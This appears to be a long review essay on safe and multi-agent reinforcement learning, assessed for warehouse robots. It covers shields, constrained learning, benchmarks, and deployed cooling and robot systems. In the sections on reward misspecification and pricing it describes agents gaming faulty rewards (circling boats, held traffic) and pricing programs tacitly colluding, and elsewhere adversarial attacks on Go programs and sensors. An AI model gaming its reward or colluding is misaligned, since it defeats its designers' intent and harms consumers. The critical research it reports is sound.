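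The perfect score on the hopping robot is the least impressive result because the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The fallback controller earned the return of 1,000 by itself, from the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps.

The experiments show safety violations early in training, before the model's margins had become reliable, although Goodall promises exploration "without compromising safety" in the abstract. The algorithm also starts by filling its replay buffer with random experience. Goodall says elsewhere that the guarantee applies only once the model is well calibrated, but a robot that learns on a warehouse floor needs the shield most early in training.

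The method also requires a lot of prior knowledge. Engineers must supply the fallback controller, the region where it is known to work, a limit on outside disturbances, and the size of the sensor noise, but not the full equations of motion. The guarantee allows a small risk at each step, and these risks add up over an episode. For the hopping robot, the permitted risk was 1 in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps, so the theorem guarantees only that at least 90% of episodes are safe, although the measured figure was 100%.

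The proof also assumes that the predicted positions are roughly normally distributed. On the easiest navigation task, Goodall's test rejected normality at 13 of the 21 time steps examined. With 5,000 samples, such a test can detect even slight departures from normality, so the margins may still have been wide enough, but the guarantee is less secure than the perfect scores suggest.

Two practical limits matter more for a warehouse. In Goodall's timings on the pole task, choosing an action took from about 0.7 seconds, when the fallback had five steps to recover, to 6.5 seconds, when it had 100. A robot that decides ten times a second has 0.1 seconds for each decision. The shield also can't yet handle moving obstacles unless the engineers know how those obstacles move, so it can't be used around packers on foot.

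### Looking further ahead

Simpler shields check only the next step, which can be too late. In the simulated town used by Ascari and colleagues, pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours, and on one map the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move whatever it chooses. An agent that turns away only once it is next to a pedestrian will therefore sometimes keep moving toward the pedestrian.

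Their remedy lets the agent choose among longer moves, called options, each of which takes it to the next junction. A network learns, by bootstrapping, the probability that the whole move will end safely. The shield then weights the agent's choices by these probabilities, which makes dangerous moves rarer without forbidding them. If the agent would otherwise choose two moves equally often, and the network estimates their chances of safety at 0.9 and 0.1, the agent takes them 90% and 10% of the time.

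On the map with the 30% slip, agents with this shield had 75% fewer training violations than agents with a one-step shield when the shield learned its safety estimates during training, and 98% fewer when it had learned them beforehand. All the methods ended with nearly optimal routes, so the extra safety reduced reward only slightly. On the larger map, the agent with the one-step shield also had few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal. Plain PPO choosing single steps didn't learn to reach it either, so the shield probably wasn't the cause. Violation counts mean little without the reward, because an agent that makes no progress also breaks few rules.

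The 98% figure appears to cover only violations from the later phase, when the agent learned its task. It may therefore leave out the earlier phase, when learning safety estimates required data about dangerous moves. The shield needs no model of how the town behaves, but it needs correct safety rules, error-free sensors and a set of sensible moves, all of which the experimenters supplied.

Vignola and colleagues, whose method accepts a policy only if it stays within a safety limit under many sampled models, also tested it on a physical remote-controlled race car. The car had to drive round a pile of tyres while choosing actions 60 times a second, and the limit applied to the energy lost in collisions. In three runs, the method improved on a starting policy learned from recorded drives and kept the average energy loss within the limit throughout. A version that relied on the average prediction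 lost more energy in collisions during training. The method works in separate episodes, so somebody has to put the car back at the start each time.

What if there is no ready-made fallback? Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, have the program learn one, by training a second policy whose only aim is to avoid violations. Their shield also covers rules about the order of events, such as never entering an aisle until its light has turned green. It has three modes:

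- With exact transition probabilities, the shield guarantees safety from the beginning of training.
- With probabilities estimated from data, it gives a statistical guarantee that depends on having enough data.
- With no model, it learns the risk of each action directly from experience.

In the last mode, the learning signal is zero until a violation happens, so the program must encounter some violations before it can tell a risky action from a safe one, as in the example of the two identical buttons.

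### Why engineers seldom use shields

Researchers have studied shields for about a decade, but reinforcement learning engineers rarely use them. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) blame two practical barriers. First, nearly everyone who trains agents works in Python, but Tempest ran from a command line, so users had to read its output and connect it to their training code by hand. Tempest is the authors' own tool, and the only one they know of that builds shields for environments with chance events. Second, users had to describe the environment in a specialised modelling language that few of them know, and decide which details they could safely leave out.

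Their new library removes most of the first barrier. An engineer supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold, then uses a few lines of Python to wrap the shield round an existing training environment. The shield can hide unsafe actions before the agent chooses, which requires an algorithm that accepts such restrictions. Or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it, which works with any algorithm but can distort what the agent learns.

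The demonstration trained PPO agents to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with five runs per setting. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% learned quickly and fell into the lava only a few times. Unshielded agents reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another grid, where a patrolling opponent hunted the agent, the unshielded agents never learned to avoid it and their reward stayed low. The shield increased both reward and safety in this grid because the agent could learn the task without first learning how to survive.

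The threshold applies to each action, not to the whole journey. If an agent takes 50 actions that each carry a 1% risk, its chance of avoiding an accident is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The older kind of shield in Heck and colleagues' drone experiment had the same weakness.

The demonstration also avoids the harder problem of obtaining an accurate model. The software generates each model automatically from the grid's own definition, which guarantees that the model is correct. No such definition exists for a warehouse, and Pranger and Könighofer call faithful modelling "a formidable challenge". The tool also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. For an operator, most of the cost of a shield comes from building and maintaining the model, and every change of layout adds to it.

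### Obeying every limit and doing the wrong thing

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that the reward matches what the designers wanted. When it doesn't, the reward is misspecified, and this can happen without any constraint violation. The best-known example comes from Clark and Amodei's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), an OpenAI report on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The designers wanted the agent to win races, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for making progress round it.

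The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way round the course, it scored about 20% more on average than human players. A constraint on collisions would have stopped the crashes but not the circling, which breaks no rule of the game.

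Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied when such failures occur. They built faulty rewards into four simulated settings, including road traffic and the control of blood glucose, and varied the agents' abilities. More capable agents often earned more of the stated reward but achieved less of what the designers wanted, and sometimes the change was abrupt. In the traffic task, the stated reward was average speed, but the designers wanted short journeys. Larger networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast but left the held cars stationary.

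Testing a reward on a small model first may not reveal its flaws. A reward that has worked well for years may fail after an upgrade, because the old agent was never good enough to find the loophole. In a warehouse that gives one point per delivered shelf, a better robot might learn to earn points by carrying the same shelf out and back all day, without breaking any speed or distance limit.

### The coin at the end of the level

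An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels, in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on that version and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still cleared the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

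The reward was correct throughout, but getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in the data favoured one over the other. The same study found a similar failure in a maze. Agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the top right-hand corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

When the experimenters put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the failure became noticeably less common. It is surprising that so few levels were enough to help, since an agent that ignored the coin would still have succeeded in at least 98% of levels. But this remedy works only if the designers have already guessed which two goals the agent might confuse.

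*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) tests a way to keep agents from learning the wrong goal, which is to train them more on levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible score. If a few levels distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one, an agent pursuing the wrong goal does badly on them, so the program selects them more often. In simple grid worlds, this method was more robust than choosing levels at random, although it did not always succeed. It can't help if none of the available levels distinguish the goals.

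The CoinRun failure could easily occur in a warehouse. If every packing station stood along the north wall during training, a robot might learn to take shelves to the north wall rather than to the stations. After the operator moved the stations, the robot would still take shelves to that wall. Because it would drive smoothly and keep its distance from people, neither a cost function nor a shield would detect the error.

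### Do constraints solve the problem or move it?

Ray and colleagues argue that explicit constraints are the natural way to express safety, because safety engineers already work by identifying hazards and keeping systems away from them. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward. No formula converts a limit on danger into the right penalty size, so designers have to guess and test each guess by training an agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a constraint, designers state the limit directly, and the algorithm can search for the right penalty size.

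Ray and colleagues also answer the main objection to constraints, that somebody still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong just as easily as the reward. They reply that programs can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already learn rewards. They add that prohibitions should carry over between jobs better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture and their experiments don't test it.

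Safety Gym cannot test whether the designers left a hazard out of the cost function, because it uses the same cost function to train the agent and to grade it. The agent could drive through a forgotten hazard and still get a perfect safety score. An earlier suite, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, avoids this problem by giving the agent one reward and judging it by a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Kushwaha and colleagues mention that suite as a test of badly specified goals, and they treat reward specification as complementary to constraints, so an agent would need both.

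That seems right, and the experiments suggest where each is useful. Constraints work best for harms that designers can name in advance and sensors can detect, such as excess speed or a short distance to an obstacle. The CoastRunners and CoinRun agents failed at the task itself, where there was no forbidden event to list. Even a simple limit can go wrong in the way the critics describe. If the robots detect packers by their electronic badges, the cost function will not record near misses with visitors, who don't have badges. The training curves would not show this problem, so the operator would learn of it from complaints or an accident log.

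## Experiments with several learning agents

When several agents learn together, a good score may depend as much on the other agents as on the algorithm. A team can do well because its members have adapted to one another's habits, or because its opponent always does the same thing. Researchers have therefore tested agents with familiar and unfamiliar team-mates and against rivals and attackers, and the results differ sharply.

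### StarCraft battles that agents could win blind

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has long been the most popular test of cooperative learning. It consists of 14 small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier and can't send messages, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. According to *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent sees only what is within 9 units of it, and a battle ends when one side has no soldiers left or time runs out. In one battle, six soldiers have to block a narrow corridor so that 24 weaker enemies can't surround them.

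By 2022, the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most maps. To test whether the agents were reacting to what they saw, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (*SMACv2*, 2022) trained blind versions of QMIX and MAPPO (PPO with a centralised critic). A blind agent received only its identity number and the time step, so it could learn only a fixed routine. On several maps, blind MAPPO did as well as the normal version. At least one of the two blind methods learned a good policy on ten of the 14 maps.

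Fixed routines worked because each battle started with the same soldiers in the same places, and chance had little effect afterwards. Warehouse robots that had memorised a timetable for one day's orders could look just as well coordinated, but their coordination would break down if a lorry arrived late.

SMACv2 picks the soldiers and their starting positions at random for every battle, and it varies how far different soldiers can see and shoot. An optional, harder setting guarantees a view of an enemy only to the first agent that spots it, so the others have to infer the enemy's position from that agent's behaviour. Ellis and colleagues wanted this setting because hidden information tests teamwork only if one agent needs it, can't work it out alone, and has a team-mate who knows it. Blind policies failed on SMACv2, and the leading algorithms struggled in many of its scenarios.

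Randomising the soldiers does not change the enemy's tactics. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the tactics in SMAX, a similar set of battles. MAPPO and QMIX won almost every battle against the opponent they had trained against, but their win rates fell sharply against modified opponents. Training against several strategies helped only partly, as the teams then won about 60% of battles against strategies they had met and about 20% against new ones.

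This gap narrowed only slightly when a network inferred the opponent's strategy from the battle so far. Kim and colleagues argue that a team can recognise an opponent's strategy without knowing how to respond to it. Their method adds a reward for changing the team's position in ways likely to alter the opponent's next actions, and it did better against both familiar and new strategies. The opponents reacted to the team but did not learn, so the experiment doesn't cover opponents that adapt over time.

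### Independent learners against centralised ones

Independent PPO (IPPO) replaces MAPPO's centralised critic with a value function based only on each agent's own observations. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) found that MAPPO matched or beat the leading value-decomposition methods on most SMAC maps, and that IPPO usually came close to MAPPO. The IPPO agents were not fully independent, because agents of the same kind shared one set of network weights and so learned from one another's experience.

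One reason for the close result is that, in theory, separate and centralised critics can produce the same average policy update. Another is that if an agent can win in SMAC without observing the battlefield, a critic that observes all of it helps little. The close result is therefore weak evidence that independent learning would be enough in a warehouse, where orders and obstacles change all day.

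The ranking of methods also changes with the reward and the size of the team. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), IPPO won no battles on three ordinary SMAC maps with sparse rewards, but it won a fair share on SMACv2, which researchers generally consider harder. This is probably because random starting positions put agents in more varied situations, so they need to explore less on their own. With five agents on SMACv2, MAPPO did better than a method that learns to reach a stated goal instead of maximising a designed reward, but with ten agents the goal-reaching method won more often.

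SMACv2 also seems to separate good methods from mediocre ones better than SMAC does. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a more elaborate way to divide credit among agents. This method outperformed the others overall on SMAC, but on SMACv2 it beat every one of them by a statistically significant margin.

In *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*, Rogalski and Welikala (2026) had four simulated agents move around a network of places to keep information about those places up to date. The agents exchanged nothing, even during training. Average uncertainty was 26.3% lower than under a centralised policy. This is surprising, because a central controller could in principle imitate any set of independent agents. The centralised policy probably did worse because it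 was hard to train. The independent agents also had a filter that steered them towards the places they knew least about, which is very nearly the task itself, so the filter may account for much of the improvement.

Independent exploration can also undo a team's progress. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's reward drops when one agent tries something new. Its partners' training attributes the drop to a failure of their own actions, and their coordination collapses.

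The usual method adds a novelty bonus to the reward. Suppose a move sets the team back by 0.2 but earns a novelty score of 5, which the designers weight at 0.1. The sum is +0.3, so training encourages the harmful move. Son and colleagues instead use the smaller of the move's effect on the task and its novelty minus a target. Here the smaller figure is −0.2, so training discourages the move. Their method outperformed strong alternatives on three sets of simulated tasks, including SMAX.

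### Larger teams and changing members

More agents don't always make a task harder. In experiments by Ellis and colleagues, blind agents achieved high win rates with 27 soldiers against 30, but never learned a good policy with five against six. The number of soldiers mattered less than how precisely they had to react. So an operator can't predict how a method will do with 120 robots just from how it did with 12.

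Researchers have poorer measurements of the effect of agents joining and leaving. In *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) trained DQN and MAPPO agents to fight fires on a three-by-three grid. Agents sometimes had to leave to recharge or repair equipment, new fires broke out, and the agents' range and power changed. Each of these changes lowered the average reward, and combining them lowered it most. Training also took about 1.2 times as long to converge.

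Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute the lower scores to faulty credit assignment, citing noisier training losses. But a team with an absent member and extra fires has a harder task, so even perfect agents would score lower. The study doesn't report the best achievable score in each condition, so its results don't show how much of the drop comes from each cause. The evaluation used 250 runs but only one random seed, on a grid where the agents couldn't move.

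They also cite an earlier mapping experiment in which removing one agent made the task take about 50% longer and removing two made it take nearly three times as long. A team of three that divided its work evenly would slow down by about this much even with perfect coordination, since two workers need 1.5 times as long as three and one needs three times as long. The figures therefore don't show that coordination broke down. A useful test would compare the reduced team with a team of the same size that had trained together from the start.

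### Strangers as partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Agents that train with copies of themselves invent conventions that work only with partners that have learned them. For example, a hint about red cards might come to mean "play your oldest card".

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm. Agents that averaged about 24 points with their training partners averaged only about 2.5 with agents from other runs. To fix this, the researchers relabelled the colours at random for each partner during training, so that no code could depend on a particular colour. Together with an extra training task, this raised the score with agents from other runs to about 22 and hardly changed the score with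 training partners. In a small test with human players, the new agents averaged about 16 points and the old ones about 9.

Agents can therefore score very high in training and still fail almost completely with a new partner. The remedy also depends on designers knowing which features of the game are interchangeable. The colours in Hanabi are clearly interchangeable, but the two sides of a warehouse aisle may not be if one has a fire door.

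The cooking game Overcooked tests spatial coordination. Two cooks in a cramped kitchen put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it, while trying not to block each other. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) found that agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human play did better with people.

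In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided the expense of recording people by training an agent with a varied set of artificial partners. They trained the partners from different random seeds and included early, clumsy versions of each. The resulting agent worked better with people than agents trained by self-play or with a model that imitates people, and people preferred it. This suggests training each warehouse robot with many kinds of partner, including incompetent ones.

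Overcooked has a weakness similar to SMAC's. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues also trained agents on situations that an unfamiliar partner might cause, such as a cook standing in an unusual place. Separately trained agents then worked well together. Most of the earlier failures had come from positions the agents had never seen, and few from incompatible conventions. The distinction matters to an operator because more varied training fixes the first problem, while the second requires some agreement between the two robot makers.

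### Mixed motives and pricing

In many groups, the members' goals partly conflict. *Melting Pot*, a test suite that Leibo, Dueñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced in 2021, contains many games with this kind of conflict. In one, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, but each player does better by picking apples while others clean.

Agents first train among themselves. The experimenters then place them in the same game with other agents whose policies are fixed. Sometimes the trained agents are the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers, and sometimes they are the newcomers. The first version of the suite had more than 80 such tests, and the trained agents often scored well below reference agents that had practised on the tests themselves. These tests can reveal that an agent cooperates only with the agents it trained with, or that it is easy to exploit. But the suite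 doesn't show how a mixed population would develop, because the fixed agents can't learn new ways to retaliate.

Cooperation among agents can harm people outside the group, as in pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each saw only the prices from the previous period and received its own profit as reward. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

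In the main version, the competitive price is about 1.47, at which each firm earns 0.223 per period. A cartel would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 each. The study measured

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.85, each firm earns about 0.32.

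High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, the experimenters forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then climbed back over the next few periods. That pattern makes undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels hold together. The gain in profit was smaller with three or four firms but did not disappear.

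These learners were tabular, so the study isn't direct evidence about deep reinforcement learning. Learning also took hundreds of thousands of periods. At one price change a day, 500,000 periods would take nearly 1,400 years, although a firm could train its program in a simulator first.

Economists disagree about what the result means. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, showed that the outcome depends on how a program learns. When the program also used basic knowledge of demand to update its estimates for prices it hadn't charged, prices fell close to the competitive level.

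Studies that use neural networks have produced mixed results on collusion. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replaced the table with a DQN and found that the programs learned to collude much faster. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods in several simulated markets and found that tabular Q-learning colluded more than the deep methods, with PPO among the least prone to collusion. A regulator therefore can't judge the risk just by knowing that a firm uses reinforcement learning. The algorithm, the information it receives and the number of competitors all matter, as do prices in real markets, which simulations can't supply.

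### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It had learned to exploit one blind spot and hardly anything else about Go. People could learn to exploit the same weakness without a computer's help.

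This happened even though KataGo had played millions of games against a strong opponent, itself. In self-play, a program mainly faces moves that it would make itself, so a mistake that it never exploits can go uncorrected indefinitely.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, alternating between training new attackers and training the program to resist them, and using a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defences respectively. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original attack, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples of the problem, but its underlying cause remained.

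Go is an easy case for a defender because the rules are fixed, the players have perfect information, and the program is far stronger than it needs to be. A warehouse has none of these advantages. An operator could usefully train an attacker against its robots in a simulator before the warehouse opens, even though few people would do so, because it is hard to infer the robots' worst-case performance from their average performance.

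### Safety limits shared by a team

Gu and colleagues tested multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) on simulated robots whose joints they had divided among several agents. They also tested MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty to MAPPO. Both methods kept costs within their limits while earning rewards comparable with those of strong unconstrained methods.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable to MACPO. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on a simulated hand controlled jointly by six agents. MAPPO-Lagrangian averaged a safety cost of zero per episode and a reward of 619, while MACPO averaged a cost of 66 and a reward of 526. MACPO's guarantee covers only an idealised procedure, so these results don't contradict it.

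MACPO also did badly in the experiments on SafeDiSTL, a method by Zheng and colleagues that divides blame for a shared violation according to each agent's influence. In the main task, three agents push a package past obstacles to a goal. The package weighs 50 times as much as an agent, so no agent can steer it quickly. The table shows the percentage of test runs that succeeded, averaged over six training seeds with 500 runs each. The "equal blame" row gives the best of four versions that share the penalty equally.

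| Method | Reached goal, one obstacle | Kept clear, one obstacle | Did both, one obstacle | Did both, three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety limit | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Equal blame | 8.4 | 75.3 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 | 3.5 |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL succeeded safely about five times as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian. Part of that lead could come from how the networks were set up, since SafeDiSTL trained one network for all three agents, while MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO trained a separate one for each. The equal-blame version is a fairer comparison because it also used a single network. It kept the package clear almost as often as SafeDiSTL but seldom reached the goal, which fits the claim that equal penalties make agents block one another.

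The absolute violation rates are still too high for use around people. SafeDiSTL broke the limit in 18% of runs with one obstacle, 45% with two and 83% with three. With three obstacles, MAPPO-Lagrangian broke it slightly less often, in 79% of runs.

Unusually, SafeDiSTL penalizes the team only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the same run, and only for the increase. If the package overlaps the required clearance by 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.2, the penalties are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which add up to the worst overlap, 0.3. An agent therefore has a reason to avoid a severe violation but none to end a mild one quickly.

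In a second task, six agents control how much traffic enters a shared city centre. SafeDiSTL almost eliminated overcrowding while completing 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. But one version that divides blame equally among the agents did at least as well, with 79% of the trips and nearly as little overcrowding. The gains here more likely came from the new way of counting violations, since they evidently didn't come from dividing blame by influence. With only a change to the rule for adjusting that version's penalty, the limit had no effect. A safety result that depends so heavily on one training setting needs to be checked again on every new task.

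The third task required four agents to stay within radio range of each other while passing through gaps. SafeDiSTL kept contact and reached the destination in 44% of runs, compared with 33% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. All three tasks were simulations, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet tried the method on physical robots.

### False sensor readings

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attack that slightly alters what a few agents observe after training. The changes are chosen to increase the safety cost even if the other agents try to compensate. The attack assumes full access to the agents' networks, so the test examines the worst case more than it predicts what is likely to happen.

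When three of the six agents were compromised, the average safety cost of MAPPO-Lagrangian on the simulated hand rose from 0 to 21.4. Its reward also rose slightly, from 619 to 627, so an operator who monitored only completed tasks would have noticed nothing wrong. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the recorded one and raising an alarm when they diverge.

Random errors of the same maximum size had no effect on MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost. But for MACPO, random errors in three agents raised the cost from 66 to 129, compared with 130 under the deliberate attack. Ordinary sensor faults could therefore be as dangerous as sabotage for some policies, and engineers can test for such faults without special knowledge of attacks.

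Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the one-step damage that grows with the square of the number of compromised agents. The measured damage grew more slowly. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was 8.3 with one compromised agent, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three, while quadratic growth would have raised it to about 75 with three. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that safety rules can make agents more predictable and so easier to attack. That is plausible, but testing it would require attacking comparable agents without safety training, and all four methods they attacked had it.

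### Late and lost messages

Most multi-agent methods assume that messages between agents arrive instantly and intact. Suppose two robots in a building move towards each other, each at 2 m/s, and each relies on a report of the other's position that is 0.3 seconds old. Each has moved 0.6 metres since its report, so they are 1.2 metres closer together than the reports indicate.

*Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for coping with late or lost messages. Some agents use a neural network with memory to estimate the present from old messages. Others send a message only when it differs enough from the last one, and receivers keep using the stored copy until it expires. This saves bandwidth and covers short gaps, but a receiver can't immediately tell whether nothing has changed or a message was lost. A third method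 learns how long each agent should wait for messages before acting, since waiting longer gives the agent better information but slows its reactions.

One system in the survey fills gaps in communication by interpolating between the messages that arrive and predicting how the situation will develop. Its training remained stable with up to 30% of the information missing, in simulated tasks that included SMAC. This result concerns training stability, not safety. An average loss rate also doesn't show how losses cluster. If a robot sends ten messages a second and each has an independent 30% chance of being lost, five or more in a row will be lost about once a minute, leaving a gap of roughly half a second. If a steel shelf blocks the radio signal, the gap can last until the robot moves, even if the average loss over the day is far below 30%.

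Liu and colleagues describe a method for protecting agents from false messages. Each agent makes decisions based on different random subsets of the messages it receives, then combines them to choose its action. This guarantees that false messages have a limited effect on the agent's decisions as long as attackers control fewer than half of the agents.

Most algorithms also assume that agents act and check their limits at fixed intervals, so agents can break a limit between checks even when communication is perfect. In the radio-contact task, agents could move up to 0.06 metres relative to one another between checks, so Zheng and colleagues set the limit 0.175 metres inside the true radio range. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, instead describe motion in continuous time, allow irregular intervals between decisions,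 and train agents to reduce the worst violation at any moment. Their method outperformed existing safe multi-agent methods on simulated particles and robots. Engineers who keep fixed intervals can use a margin like the one in the radio task if they know how fast everything nearby can move and how old the agents' information may be.

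## Evidence from deployed robots, control systems, health programmes and markets

Learning agents already control walking robots, cooling systems in buildings and the shape of fusion plasmas, although nobody has solved the problems described so far. Engineers mostly worked around these problems by letting the agent learn where mistakes did little harm, giving it a narrow job, and usually keeping an older controller running beside it.

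### How far robots have got

Tang and colleagues grade robot studies from level 0, for methods tested only in simulation, to level 5, for commercial products. Levels 1 and 2 cover laboratory tests, and levels 3 and 4 cover tests in real working conditions, which are restricted at level 3 and varied at level 4. The grade describes how mature a solution is for its own task, regardless of how easy the task is.

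Walking on four legs is the most mature skill. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics report using deep reinforcement learning in their four-legged robots, for jobs such as industrial inspection and delivery. Two-legged robots are further behind, partly because they fall over more easily and cost more to test. Drones have matched champion human pilots in races, but most tests of learned flight control take place indoors with no obstacles.

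The grades for wheeled robots matter more for a warehouse. Most commercial robots still navigate with conventional mapping and planning software, because learned systems are harder to explain and less dependable in new places. Work on multi-robot systems is far less mature. In one of the few studies close to warehouse work, a small fleet of robots learned not to block one another on a mock factory floor.

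Robots that work with people are also far behind, and a newer survey suggests this has changed little. According to *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026), the methods closest to industrial use only adjust how stiffly a robot arm responds to a person's push. Methods that treat the person as a second decision-maker have produced almost no deployed systems. People adapt to the robot while it adapts to them, which can weaken several safeguards at once. If a robot learned from recorded demonstrations and has a safety filter calibrated on old data, both can become unreliable together, so the filter gives less protection than it seems to.

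### Train in simulation, then freeze

The most mature robots usually learn entirely in simulation. Engineers vary simulated properties such as friction, weight and motor strength from one episode to the next, then copy the finished policy onto the robot, where it stops learning. If the simulated motors ranged from 80% to 120% of their rated strength, a robot whose motors deliver 93% should be within the range the policy was trained on.

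The variation is necessary because even small modelling errors or delays can make a policy unstable on real hardware, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* notes. This is closed-loop instability rather than a training failure. Engineers also record how the real motors respond and build that response into the simulator.

A robot with a frozen policy no longer explores, so it doesn't try random actions next to a packer. Training can't collapse during a shift, and engineers can test exactly the policy that will run. According to Tang and colleagues, most work on four-legged robots that learn on the physical machine has not gone beyond limited laboratory tests.

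A frozen policy can still adjust in ways it learned during training. In one common method, a "teacher" policy learns with full information about the simulated ground, and a "student" policy learns to copy it using only the robot's sensors and recent history. If the robot's feet have just slipped, the student can infer that the floor is slippery and adjust the robot's gait. But it can't learn to handle a fault that the simulator never included. If the floor, load or fleet changes, the operator may have to retrain and retest the policy.

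### Cooling two buildings without a simulator

Some engineers have no accurate simulator in which to train an agent. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned from the buildings it controlled. DeepMind and Google ran it with Trane, a building-management company, at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent read about 50 measurements and chose 12 settings for the chilling plant, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. The less energy the plant used, the higher the reward.

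The agent did not operate the machines directly. It sent target values to the existing controllers, and the building's own software checked each action and could change it. The agent also had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. The program could guarantee the limits on actions by never proposing a forbidden one, but it had to predict the sensor readings. It trained several networks and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. An action passed only if

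predicted reading + α × disagreement ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 10 °C. If the networks predict a mean of 9.4 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, and α is 2, the total is 10.2 °C, so the program rejects the action even though the mean prediction is within the limit. The program sampled about 100,000 actions at each step and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use among those that passed. If none passed, control went back to the old rules.

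The method also avoided bootstrapping, and so the deadly triad, because its networks learned from the energy the plant actually used over a fixed period after each action. Building managers found a fixed period easier to understand than a discount factor.

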